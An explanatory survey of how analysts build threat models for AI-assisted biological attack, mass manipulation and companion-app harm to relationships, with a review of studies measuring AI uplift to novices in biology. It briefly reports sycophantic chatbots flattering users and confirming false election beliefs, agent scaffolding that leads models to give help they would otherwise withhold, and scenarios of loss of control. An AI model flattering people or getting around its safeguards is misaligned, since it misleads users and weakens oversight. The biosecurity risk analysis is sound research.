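# Threat models for AI misuse and social harm: biological attack, mass manipulation and the erosion of human relationships

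## Misuse, social harm and self-improvement: the terms and the division

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and how bad the result would be. Security engineers have long written threat models for computer networks. AI companies, government institutes and academics now write them for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which handle many kinds of task, from drafting letters to explaining virology papers. A threat model for AI also covers how much the AI system contributes to the harm, which is often the hardest part to fill in. The harms that analysts describe in this way include biological attack, mass manipulation and the erosion of human relationships.

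In a biological attack, someone deliberately releases a pathogen or a toxin to make people ill or kill them. Such an attack takes skills that few people who want to kill strangers have, and AI might supply some of them. For example, a man with two years of university biology and a grudge might ask a chatbot for help with a practical problem that would once have made him give up.

Mass manipulation means changing what large numbers of people believe or do without their fully understanding that anyone is influencing them, or how. Propagandists did this long before AI, but a language model lets them write more, write faster and answer each reader individually. In the month before a foreign election, a contractor might run five thousand fake social media accounts posing as local voters, each able to chat about bus routes as well as the candidates.

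The erosion of human relationships does not require anyone to intend harm. Many people now talk to chatbots for company, some of them through "AI companion" apps that play a friend or a partner, and the fear is that these conversations replace human ones. A student who moves to a new city, for example, might find the app easier to talk to than the people in her hall of residence, spend two hours on it every night, and have nobody to eat with by spring.

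None of these harms requires AI to improve itself or turn against its users. In each case the chatbot does what someone asked, or what its developer trained it to do. The damage comes from one person's purpose, or from many people doing the same ordinary thing. Researchers can therefore study all three with existing systems, although law and safety limit what they can try in biology.

The evidence so far is uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research published before December 2025. It records that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. In many experiments, AI-written material changed people's beliefs, often as effectively as human-written material, but the report found little evidence that such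 influence was widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. Some studies of companion apps linked heavy use with more loneliness, while others found less loneliness or no measurable change.

### Who causes the harm, and what AI adds

Misuse is a person or group deliberately using AI to cause harm. Social harm builds up from many people's ordinary use of AI and doesn't require an attacker. The two differ in intention, which can be hard to classify. A company that tunes a companion app to keep people talking intends to earn money. If its users drift away from their friends, that is social harm, even if the company should have foreseen it. If an executive then reads the internal research, understands the damage and orders staff to keep tuning the app the same way, reasonable people will disagree about whether that is misuse.

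Bengio and colleagues define threat modelling as looking for vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipating how people could exploit or misuse it, or how it could otherwise cause harm. This definition covers both misuse and social harm, even though the word "threat" suggests an enemy and a threat model for social harm has none.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. The baseline is the level of performance, or of risk, without AI. Suppose 5 in 100 beginners finish a laboratory exercise with a search engine and a textbook, and 9 in 100 finish it when they also have a chatbot. The baseline is 5%, and the uplift is 4 percentage points, or a factor of 1.8. Both figures are correct but sound quite different, so readers need the baseline to interpret a headline that gives only one.

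The choice of baseline can decide the result. Bengio and colleagues list an early experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written political propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda raised it by 23 points. The AI text's effect is large on its own, but the text was no more persuasive than what propagandists already had. AI might still make propaganda cheaper or more plentiful, but that needs a separate measurement.

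### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

Likelihood is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period, usually a year. Severity is how much damage it does if it occurs. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the two, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. The product is the expected harm:

expected harm = probability of the event × damage if it happens

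In an invented example, a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people. The baseline expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year. If AI raises the chance to 1.5%, expected harm rises to 150 deaths a year, 50 of them due to AI. If AI also makes the attack deadlier, so that it would kill 12,000 people, expected harm rises to 180 deaths a year, 80 of them due to AI. These figures are averages over a very long run of hypothetical years, and in nearly every actual year there would be no deaths from such an attack.

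Two very different risks can have the same expected number of deaths. A 0.1% yearly chance of a million deaths gives 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year, the same as a harm that is certain to kill a thousand people every year. Someone who counts every death the same, and cares about nothing else, should spend as much to remove one as the other, but would have to use different methods.

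With the steady harm, officials can count the deaths, try a measure in one region, count again, and drop the measure if it fails. A risk of 0.1% a year gives them almost nothing to count. The chance of ten years passing without an event is 99% at that rate, and still 90% at 1% a year. An analyst who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 48% after ten years without an event. Analysts therefore have to base their estimates on other evidence, such as experiments on single steps of an attack or the judgement of specialists. Protections must also be in place before the first event, when there is no earlier failure to learn from.

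The estimates also differ in how uncertain they are. A count of a thousand deaths may be off by a few dozen, but a probability of 0.1% could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction, which puts the expected harm anywhere from 100 to 10,000 deaths a year.

The million deaths also happen together. A large country's hospitals can cope with a thousand extra deaths over a year, but not with a million in a season. People then die of heart attacks and infected wounds because no hospital beds are free. A careful analyst adds those deaths to the severity, so the two risks are not quite equal. Some people would also give deaths in a catastrophe more weight than the same number spread out over time. Multiplying probability by severity cannot settle whether they are right, because the dispute is about values.

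Biological attack resembles the rare case, while the erosion of relationships is closer to the steady one, with two complications. First, likelihood there is more the share of users harmed than the chance of an event, and even a tiny share can be many people. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. They put weekly users at 700 million in 2025, so that is roughly a million people. Second, attachment is not in itself damage, and loneliness cannot be counted in deaths, so an analyst needs some other measure of severity before multiplying it by likelihood.

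### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. As long as human researchers choose the experiments and check the results, their number and working hours limit how fast AI improves. If AI systems took over most of that work, the limit would loosen, and each generation could be a better researcher than the one that built it. Takeoff is the period in which AI capabilities might rise very quickly for this reason. Bengio and colleagues observe that if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier, decades of progress could happen in years. They add that slow, large-scale experiments could hold the process back, and that experts disagree about how much it will accelerate progress. Analysts treat self-improvement as a separate family of risk because,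 when they model misuse or social harm, they can assume a fixed AI system, either an existing one or one slightly better, and ask what people will do with it. During a takeoff, the system a laboratory runs in autumn might bear little resemblance to the one it tested in spring, so tests, safeguards and laws would all go out of date together. The gravest scenarios in this family also involve loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with extreme difficulty, or never. The man with the grudge could misuse a chatbot without a takeoff or loss of control, though a takeoff could give him a more capable one.

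### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories by mechanism of harm. Malicious use is deliberate, and includes crime with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures and unexpected behaviour, from a fabricated citation in a legal brief to loss of control. Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and include disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to form their own beliefs and goals and to act on them.

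Biological attack belongs under malicious use, and the erosion of relationships belongs under systemic risks. The discussion of autonomy there covers AI companions, alongside evidence that people can lose skills they hand over to a machine. Recursive self-improvement has no category of its own, which makes sense because the categories are for harms and self-improvement is a way for capabilities to grow. Bengio and colleagues discuss it as one thing that could accelerate progress in their account of how capabilities might develop by 2030. They place loss of control under malfunctions.

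They also warn that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Other institutions divide the field differently. The term most likely to mislead is "systemic risk", which in the European Union's AI Act means risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant impact. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might therefore pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense and a malicious-use risk in the sense of Bengio and colleagues. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, a United Nations assessment of July 2026, has seven domains that mostly follow areas of life. It puts security in one domain, information and democracy in another, and individual flourishing and child safety in a third, so the three harms would probably be separated. Dividing by mechanism is more useful for threat modelling,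 because the mechanism determines where anyone could intervene, though the panel's arrangement may suit a ministry with a fixed remit.

Manipulation falls on the border between misuse and social harm. Bengio and colleagues discuss it under malicious use and focus on people who manipulate deliberately, such as criminals who talk victims out of money and political actors who spread extremist views. They also describe manipulation with no attacker. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate pleasing answers highly, so the training can favour flattery and agreement over accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Products tuned for engagement can also foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. These cases do not fit easily under the usual definition of manipulation, which is influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness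 or understanding. It is hard to say whose goal a sycophantic chatbot serves, beyond the developer's wish that people come back.

Suppose a chatbot falsely assures a woman that officials rigged her country's last election. A foreign agency may have set it up to tell everyone this. Or she may have said so herself, and the chatbot agreed because its training rewarded agreement. She reads the same words in both cases and may come away equally convinced. In the first case, a company can find and close the agency's accounts, and the agency will respond by opening new ones. In the second, there is no attacker, and the remedy is to train the chatbot differently. An analyst therefore has to write two threat models for manipulation, one with an attacker and one without, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each separately.

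## Writing a threat model: harm, actor, pathway and baseline

To write a threat model, an analyst names the harm and how large it must be to count, names the actor, lists the steps from that actor to that harm, marks the steps that AI changes, sets the baseline, and states what observation would show that the model is wrong. The order matters because each choice narrows the next. For example, buying laboratory equipment is harder for a student than for a university, which orders it routinely, so a list of steps is of little use until the analyst has named the actor.

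The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, covers most of this procedure. Dual-use foundation models are general-purpose models that are, or could easily become, very good at tasks that endanger public safety. The institute recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before training such a model. Each profile identifies the actor, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and how much the model's abilities matter to each task.

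### Working backwards or forwards

An analyst can begin at either end of the chain. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* begins with outcomes. Meta names a catastrophe to prevent, looks for scenarios that could cause it, works out which abilities a model would need in each, and then designs its tests. One listed outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, small cells of such people learn enough science to succeed at complex laboratory work. The model abilities that would enable this include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and skill in explaining technical material to non-experts.

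Meta starts from outcomes because, it argues, the catastrophes people want to prevent change slowly, while models' abilities change with every release. This order also gives each test a purpose. The drawback is that the experts may miss some scenarios, and Meta concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated them all.

An analyst working forwards tests a model, sees what it does well, and asks who could do harm with that. This can catch abilities that nobody thought to look for, and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) are quick to run and easy to compare across models. But the analysis may stop before it identifies any harm. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of many models. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of them fell in its "yellow zone", an intermediate band of concern,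 and said that any further claim would require detailed threat modelling.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes both routes and concludes that effective threat modelling usually combines them. Developers can choose tests based on the outcomes they have identified, and a surprising test result can lead analysts to look for an outcome they missed.

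### The harm and its size

Analysts find candidate harms in past disasters, expert surveys and workshops. For cyberattacks, a 2026 report by the Frontier Model Forum suggests starting from precedents such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. Analysts then have to decide how big a harm must be to count. The British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. Righetti's 2025 report for the research organisation GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets a higher threshold, counting an outbreak as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

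A lower harm threshold includes more events, some of which have already happened, so the historical record can help with the estimate. But it also draws attention away from the events that could dominate expected harm, which have almost no precedents. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, far below both thresholds, so an analyst who worries about attacks of that kind needs a separate model.

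### The actor

A description of the actor should cover skills, numbers and money. Righetti sorts the people who might misuse AI in biology into five types:

| Actor | People and facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree; a basic set-up at home | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 people with relevant PhDs; perhaps access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
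| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs; a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million–$100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs; purpose-built facilities; plausibly state ties | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team; state-of-the-art facilities; probably state ties | $100 million–$10 billion |

For scale, he reports that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, and that Iraq spent about $80 million on its bioweapons programme. The Soviet programme cost an estimated $35 billion, more than his top band allows.

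Righetti also lists five kinds of biological agent, four ways of acquiring one and four routes to harm. With the five actors, these give 400 combinations, though many make little sense. He studies only individuals and groups of up to five, skilled or not, who make an epidemic virus themselves and release it on purpose. He calls them "lone wolves" and estimates how likely they are to succeed and how many people might die.

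He gives two reasons for this choice. Epidemics can kill more than 100,000 people, which most other biological threats could not. And lone actors are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has more room to improve their chances. The narrow scope also lets him examine each step closely, but it leaves out states, organised groups, anthrax, stolen pathogens, accidental leaks, and threats to use a weapon without releasing it. It even excludes Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. He also pays more attention to existing skills reaching more people than to experts making something new. He therefore suggests reading his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI, which holds only if he has not overestimated the part he studied.

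The focus on lone actors is also open to dispute. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, cites recent work in which researchers used AI to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. The work required expert scientists, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. On that evidence, AI may currently help a well-equipped laboratory or a capable insider more than it helps a malicious novice, who has more to gain but may be less able to use what the AI offers.

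Some actors mean no harm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), commenting on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines, expected a significant share of cases to be accidents by well-intentioned people. A researcher might follow a model's instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. A threat model for accidents doesn't have to include a motive or concealment, and it covers far more people, since nearly everyone who uses AI in a laboratory is there for a legitimate reason.

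### The steps, and where AI changes them

CSIS describes the route to harm as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The rungs are resources such as money, expertise, equipment, staff and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI may add others. The same chatbot can therefore help a national weapons programme and a person working alone by very different amounts.

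To identify where AI matters, the analyst asks what makes each step hard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes technical, operational and motivational barriers. Technical barriers are scientific, such as working out why an experiment failed, and a model's advice may lower them directly. Operational barriers include the need for money, materials and premises. A chatbot cannot supply these, but it may help someone plan around a shortage. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult, which a patient and encouraging assistant might weaken. Tests of laboratory skill would not detect a change in motivational barriers, so they are easy to overlook.

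The same exercise works for manipulation. AI can write propaganda in bulk, but political influence also requires an audience and a presence on a platform, as CSIS notes. If the contractor with five thousand fake accounts has few real followers, better writing may change very little. The analyst should record that AI makes the writing step much easier but leaves the audience step nearly unchanged, unless there is evidence that AI also helps accounts gain followers.

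Analysts must judge how finely to divide the steps. Smaller steps are easier to test, but a longer list requires more estimates that could be wrong. In biology, a detailed list might also help an attacker. Meta withholds the full steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness and security, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises care before sharing detailed threat profiles. Outsiders can therefore judge the general form of a company's threat model, but often not the estimates in it.

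### The baseline

The baseline is what the actor could already do without the model. Comparing the model's capabilities with this baseline gives an estimate of marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to account for alternatives, including existing AI models and other digital tools. If an expert would probably succeed without the model, the marginal risk from that expert is small even if the absolute risk is large.

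Developers disagree about what belongs in the baseline. In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared its models, before safeguards were applied, with a fixed baseline from 2023. Microsoft compared its models with whatever was currently available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta counted only outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' leading models. Meta has since changed its rule, and under the second version of its framework, an outcome counts as new if nobody could bring it about without general-purpose AI. Other companies' general-purpose models are no longer part of the baseline, so more outcomes qualify.

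A fixed baseline lets everyone measure risk against the same standard from year to year. But it can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. A moving baseline better reflects the decision a developer faces before a release, because withholding a model protects few people if an equally helpful one is already on sale. However, it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up.

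Suppose 5% of beginners can complete some dangerous task with textbooks and a search engine. Ten developers then release models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by one percentage point. If the rule is that a new model may add up to two points to the current rate, all ten would pass and the rate would reach 15%. If the two points were instead measured from the original 5%, the third model would fail, because it would bring the rate to 8%. An analyst can report both the model's own contribution, which matters most to its developer, and the total change since a fixed date, which matters more to a government.

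### What would show the model wrong

Because attacks are rare, years without one are weak evidence about the risk, so the analyst needs to name something that can be observed sooner. Ideally, the analyst writes this down before any testing, while nobody has a result to defend.

One option is to test the step that seems to hold people back, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a bottleneck assessment. Suppose specialists think that beginners fail because they lack laboratory skill. If beginners with a chatbot still fail at the laboratory work, a threat model in which that chatbot removes the bottleneck is wrong. But the specialists may have picked the wrong bottleneck. A threat simulation depends less on their choice, because people attempt a safe stand-in for a long sequence of steps, some people with the model and others without it, but it takes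 more time and money. The result of either test applies only to the system tested, so the threat model should name that system and be reviewed when a better one appears.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests comparing earlier risk assessments with what happened after similar models were released. If a developer predicted a surge in AI-written fraud that didn't happen, its next prediction deserves less trust.

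### Harm without an attacker

The erosion of relationships does not fit a threat profile because it has no attacker. It also fits poorly with Meta's criteria for a catastrophic outcome, one of which is that the impact be immediate or irreversible. Meta handles gradual or partly reversible harms through other safety processes. A friendship that fades over two years is lost gradually and can sometimes be revived.

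For companion apps, a more suitable form of threat model comes from the way epidemiologists study a pollutant. The analyst asks who uses the app, how much, what changes in them, and compared with whom. Heavy users are more likely to show an effect, but they may be a small share of all users. Hours spent with friends are easier to check than loneliness, but someone might see fewer friends and be happier. People who don't use companion apps make a poor comparison group because lonely people may be more likely to download one. Comparing users with their own past is better, but a student's social life changes after a move whether or not she has an app. Randomly assigning people to use the app would give the fairest comparison, but it is hard to keep this up for the years a friendship can take to fade.

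The table below gives a short threat statement for each harm. The definition of an epidemic and the limits on the lone actors are Righetti's, and the other figures are invented.

| | Biological attack | Mass manipulation | Erosion of relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and size | A deliberate epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years | A covert campaign makes 1% of voters in a national election switch sides or stay at home | After a year, heavy users spend three hours a week less with friends and family |
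| Who | 1–5 people with at most an undergraduate degree and $1 million | A contractor with 20 staff, $2 million and a foreign client | Adults under 30 who use a companion app for over an hour a day |
| Steps | Obtain the means, do the laboratory work, escape notice, start an outbreak | Set up accounts, write messages, reach voters, change minds | The app fills the evenings, the user turns down invitations, friends stop asking |
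| AI's part | Advises on planning and failed experiments; supplies no materials | Writes and personalises messages; supplies no ready-made audience | Provides company that the user might otherwise seek from people |
| Baseline | The same people with textbooks and a search engine | The same contractor and budget with human writers | Similar people without the app |
| What would count against it | Beginners with AI do no better at the hardest step than beginners without it | The contractor changes no more votes per dollar with AI than with human writers | People given the app by chance see their friends as often as people not given it |

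The manipulation statement assumes an attacker. A threat model in which sycophantic chatbots confirm people's false beliefs about an election has no attacker, so it would follow the relationships column instead.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to leave out the baseline. A chatbot's score of 80% on virology questions is less alarming if a student with a search engine could score 75%.

Another mistake is to combine the actors from one scenario with the outcome of another. Suppose a hundred amateurs could each carry out an attack that kills ten people, and one state team could carry out an attack that kills a million. Combining the number of attackers in the first case with the number of deaths in the second would give a hundred people who can each kill a million, though the example contains no such people. Meta's scenarios avoid this by matching people with low or moderate skill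 to known, medium-impact weapons, while biological weapons with new capabilities require a group with extensive resources.

Analysts also mistake a benchmark score for a risk. Harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and AI may help with only some of them. CSIS reports that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants, using mid-2025 models, found that the models had no significant effect on whether participants completed multistage laboratory work. Low scores can be more informative than high ones. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a model that fails at a task much easier than the harmful one probably poses no significant risk of that kind, but success at the easier task doesn't show whether the model poses that risk.

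Finally, some threat models describe a harm too vaguely for anyone to observe it. The claim "AI will erode trust in democracy" is consistent with almost any evidence, because trust in some part of democracy is always falling somewhere. A survey could disprove a more specific claim, such as "Within two years, the share of adults who trust the official vote count will fall five points further in regions the campaign targeted than in similar regions it did not."

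## Biological misuse: the barriers to an attack and how AI's help is measured

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to know what to make, have the laboratory skill to make it, and find materials and a place to work without anyone noticing. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview from the think tank RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker would still have to build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and would face barriers at every stage.

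Several barriers can together stop almost everyone, even if each lets some people through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one would-be attacker in ten gets past each of three barriers, and that getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past the next. Then one in a thousand succeeds (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If a chatbot raises the share who get past the knowledge barrier from 10% to 40%, the risk quadruples to four in a thousand. But if 90% could already get past that barrier without AI, even perfect advice would raise the success rate by only a ninth. A measurement of AI's help therefore means little unless the analyst also knows how many people the barrier stops without AI.

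Real barriers are not independent. A trained virologist is likely to get past several of them, so multiplying the average success rates for a mixed group underestimates the chance of overall success. AI may also help at more than one barrier. In the invented example, doubling the success rate at all three would make overall success eight times as likely.

Governments and companies can add barriers too. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures, including screening customers who order biological materials and monitoring how people use AI models. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone attacker, but a well-funded group is harder to stop this way. RAND suggests that a higher cost or a greater chance of getting caught is more likely to deter such a group.

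### More attackers, or more capable ones

AI could let more people do what trained biologists can already do, or let trained biologists do something new. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) calls the first "lowering barriers to entry" and the second "raising the ceiling of harm". The brief examines the use of biological tools by AI agents. An agent is a language model that can plan, run software and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Biological tools are specialised programs for analysing or designing biological material, and some learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text.

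These tools are hard to use because a person has to choose the right one, format the input, often write some code, and interpret the output. An agent could do much of this. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents managed the initial tasks of choosing and operating several tools. Agents can therefore lower barriers to entry without any advance in biology, by letting more people run existing tools.

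AI agents and tools would raise the maximum harm from an attack only if they helped a sophisticated group design something it could not have found by trial and error. The Forum describes what such systems could do but offers few measurements of this ability. The best-known demonstration is the AI-designed viruses that CSIS described, which infect bacteria, not humans.

AI systems are also still unreliable at planning experiments. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested how well they design their own experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the best scored below 50 out of 100. The most common experimental error by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was accepting an explanation without running a test that could have ruled out the alternatives. This error probably matters more to a group attempting something new than to someone following published work.

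Combining agents with tools also complicates testing. The Forum warns that some abilities may not show up when evaluators examine the language model and the biological tool separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable, and can even lead it to provide help it would otherwise have withheld. Most published trials with human participants have tested ordinary chatbots, so they mainly concern barriers to entry and provide little evidence about the ceiling.

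### Knowledge benchmarks

The easiest way to measure a model's knowledge is to give it an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

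This does not mean that o3 answered 94% of the questions correctly. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a correct answer must pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone guessing at random would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in a thousand with ten. Scores are therefore low even for specialists, who averaged about 22% in one comparison.

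High scores on the VCT are no longer unusual. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, a model from November 2026, among the best performers on the test's text-only questions.

METR notes that developers used to rely on low scores to help rule out risk, but models now beat experts on most such benchmarks. A high score doesn't settle whether a model poses a risk, since the model may know the answer to a well-written question and still be of little use to a person who can't write one. Scores also depend on how realistic the task is. In *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of an existing biology benchmark, models had to write their own answers and work from documents and files, and their accuracy fell by 26% to 46%.

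### Novices at a computer

A better test gives the model to people and measures what they can do with it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. They attempted eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

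AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so they were right about three and a half times as often. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

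On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks where the two could be compared. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer. Also, only ten novices answered the written questions, and each answered many, so the virology result comes from fewer people than the total of 57 suggests.

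The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. On a molecular biology test, they scored 49.2% alone and 25.3% with a novice, who presumably overruled some right answers or asked the wrong questions. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task in which everyone had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving people the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, AI helps beginners partly by finding the right source, which a determined person might eventually do without it.

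Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered them. That conclusion is fair for questions of this kind, which have legitimate uses, but it doesn't show how the same models would have responded to someone who openly asked for help making a weapon.

### Novices in a laboratory

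Trials in a physical laboratory come closest to the real problem, but they are rare because they are slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never done laboratory biology tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a task that took about three days. Five had the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024.

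Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to measure uplift well, because people without AI could mostly do it. They also found that an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

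The largest trial, the one with 153 participants that CSIS cited, had the opposite problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned the participants, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They got a goal for each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves.

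There were five tasks. The three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) together stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, the non-profit group that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
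| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed all three core tasks (the last row). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). METR notes that this result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions.

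### Reading a null result

The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI helps in a laboratory. Only nine people succeeded, so one or two more could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the rate without AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

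Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, raising the success rate from about 7% to 12%, a trial like this would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have detected the effect 73% of the time.

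Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after they knew the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but other evidence also suggests that AI helps. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

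Mid-2025 chatbots probably gave novices a modest advantage in the laboratory, and a very large advantage is unlikely. Even at the top of the interval for the core tasks, only about 17 in 100 such novices would have finished. To estimate a yearly risk of deaths from these figures, an analyst must also make assumptions about who attempts an attack and what happens if they succeed.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a working laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. Their virus was also easier to make than some dangerous ones. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

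### Why the exam and the laboratory disagree

Part of the gap comes from the user. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details are relevant or recognise a wrong answer. Two in five people in Hong's AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

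Another explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words and is usually learned through practice. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Specialists in weapons proliferation have long argued that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public, because an attacker who downloads a protocol still needs years of experience to make it work.

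Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that this protection is weaker than it sounds. They say the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students compete each year to engineer biological systems.

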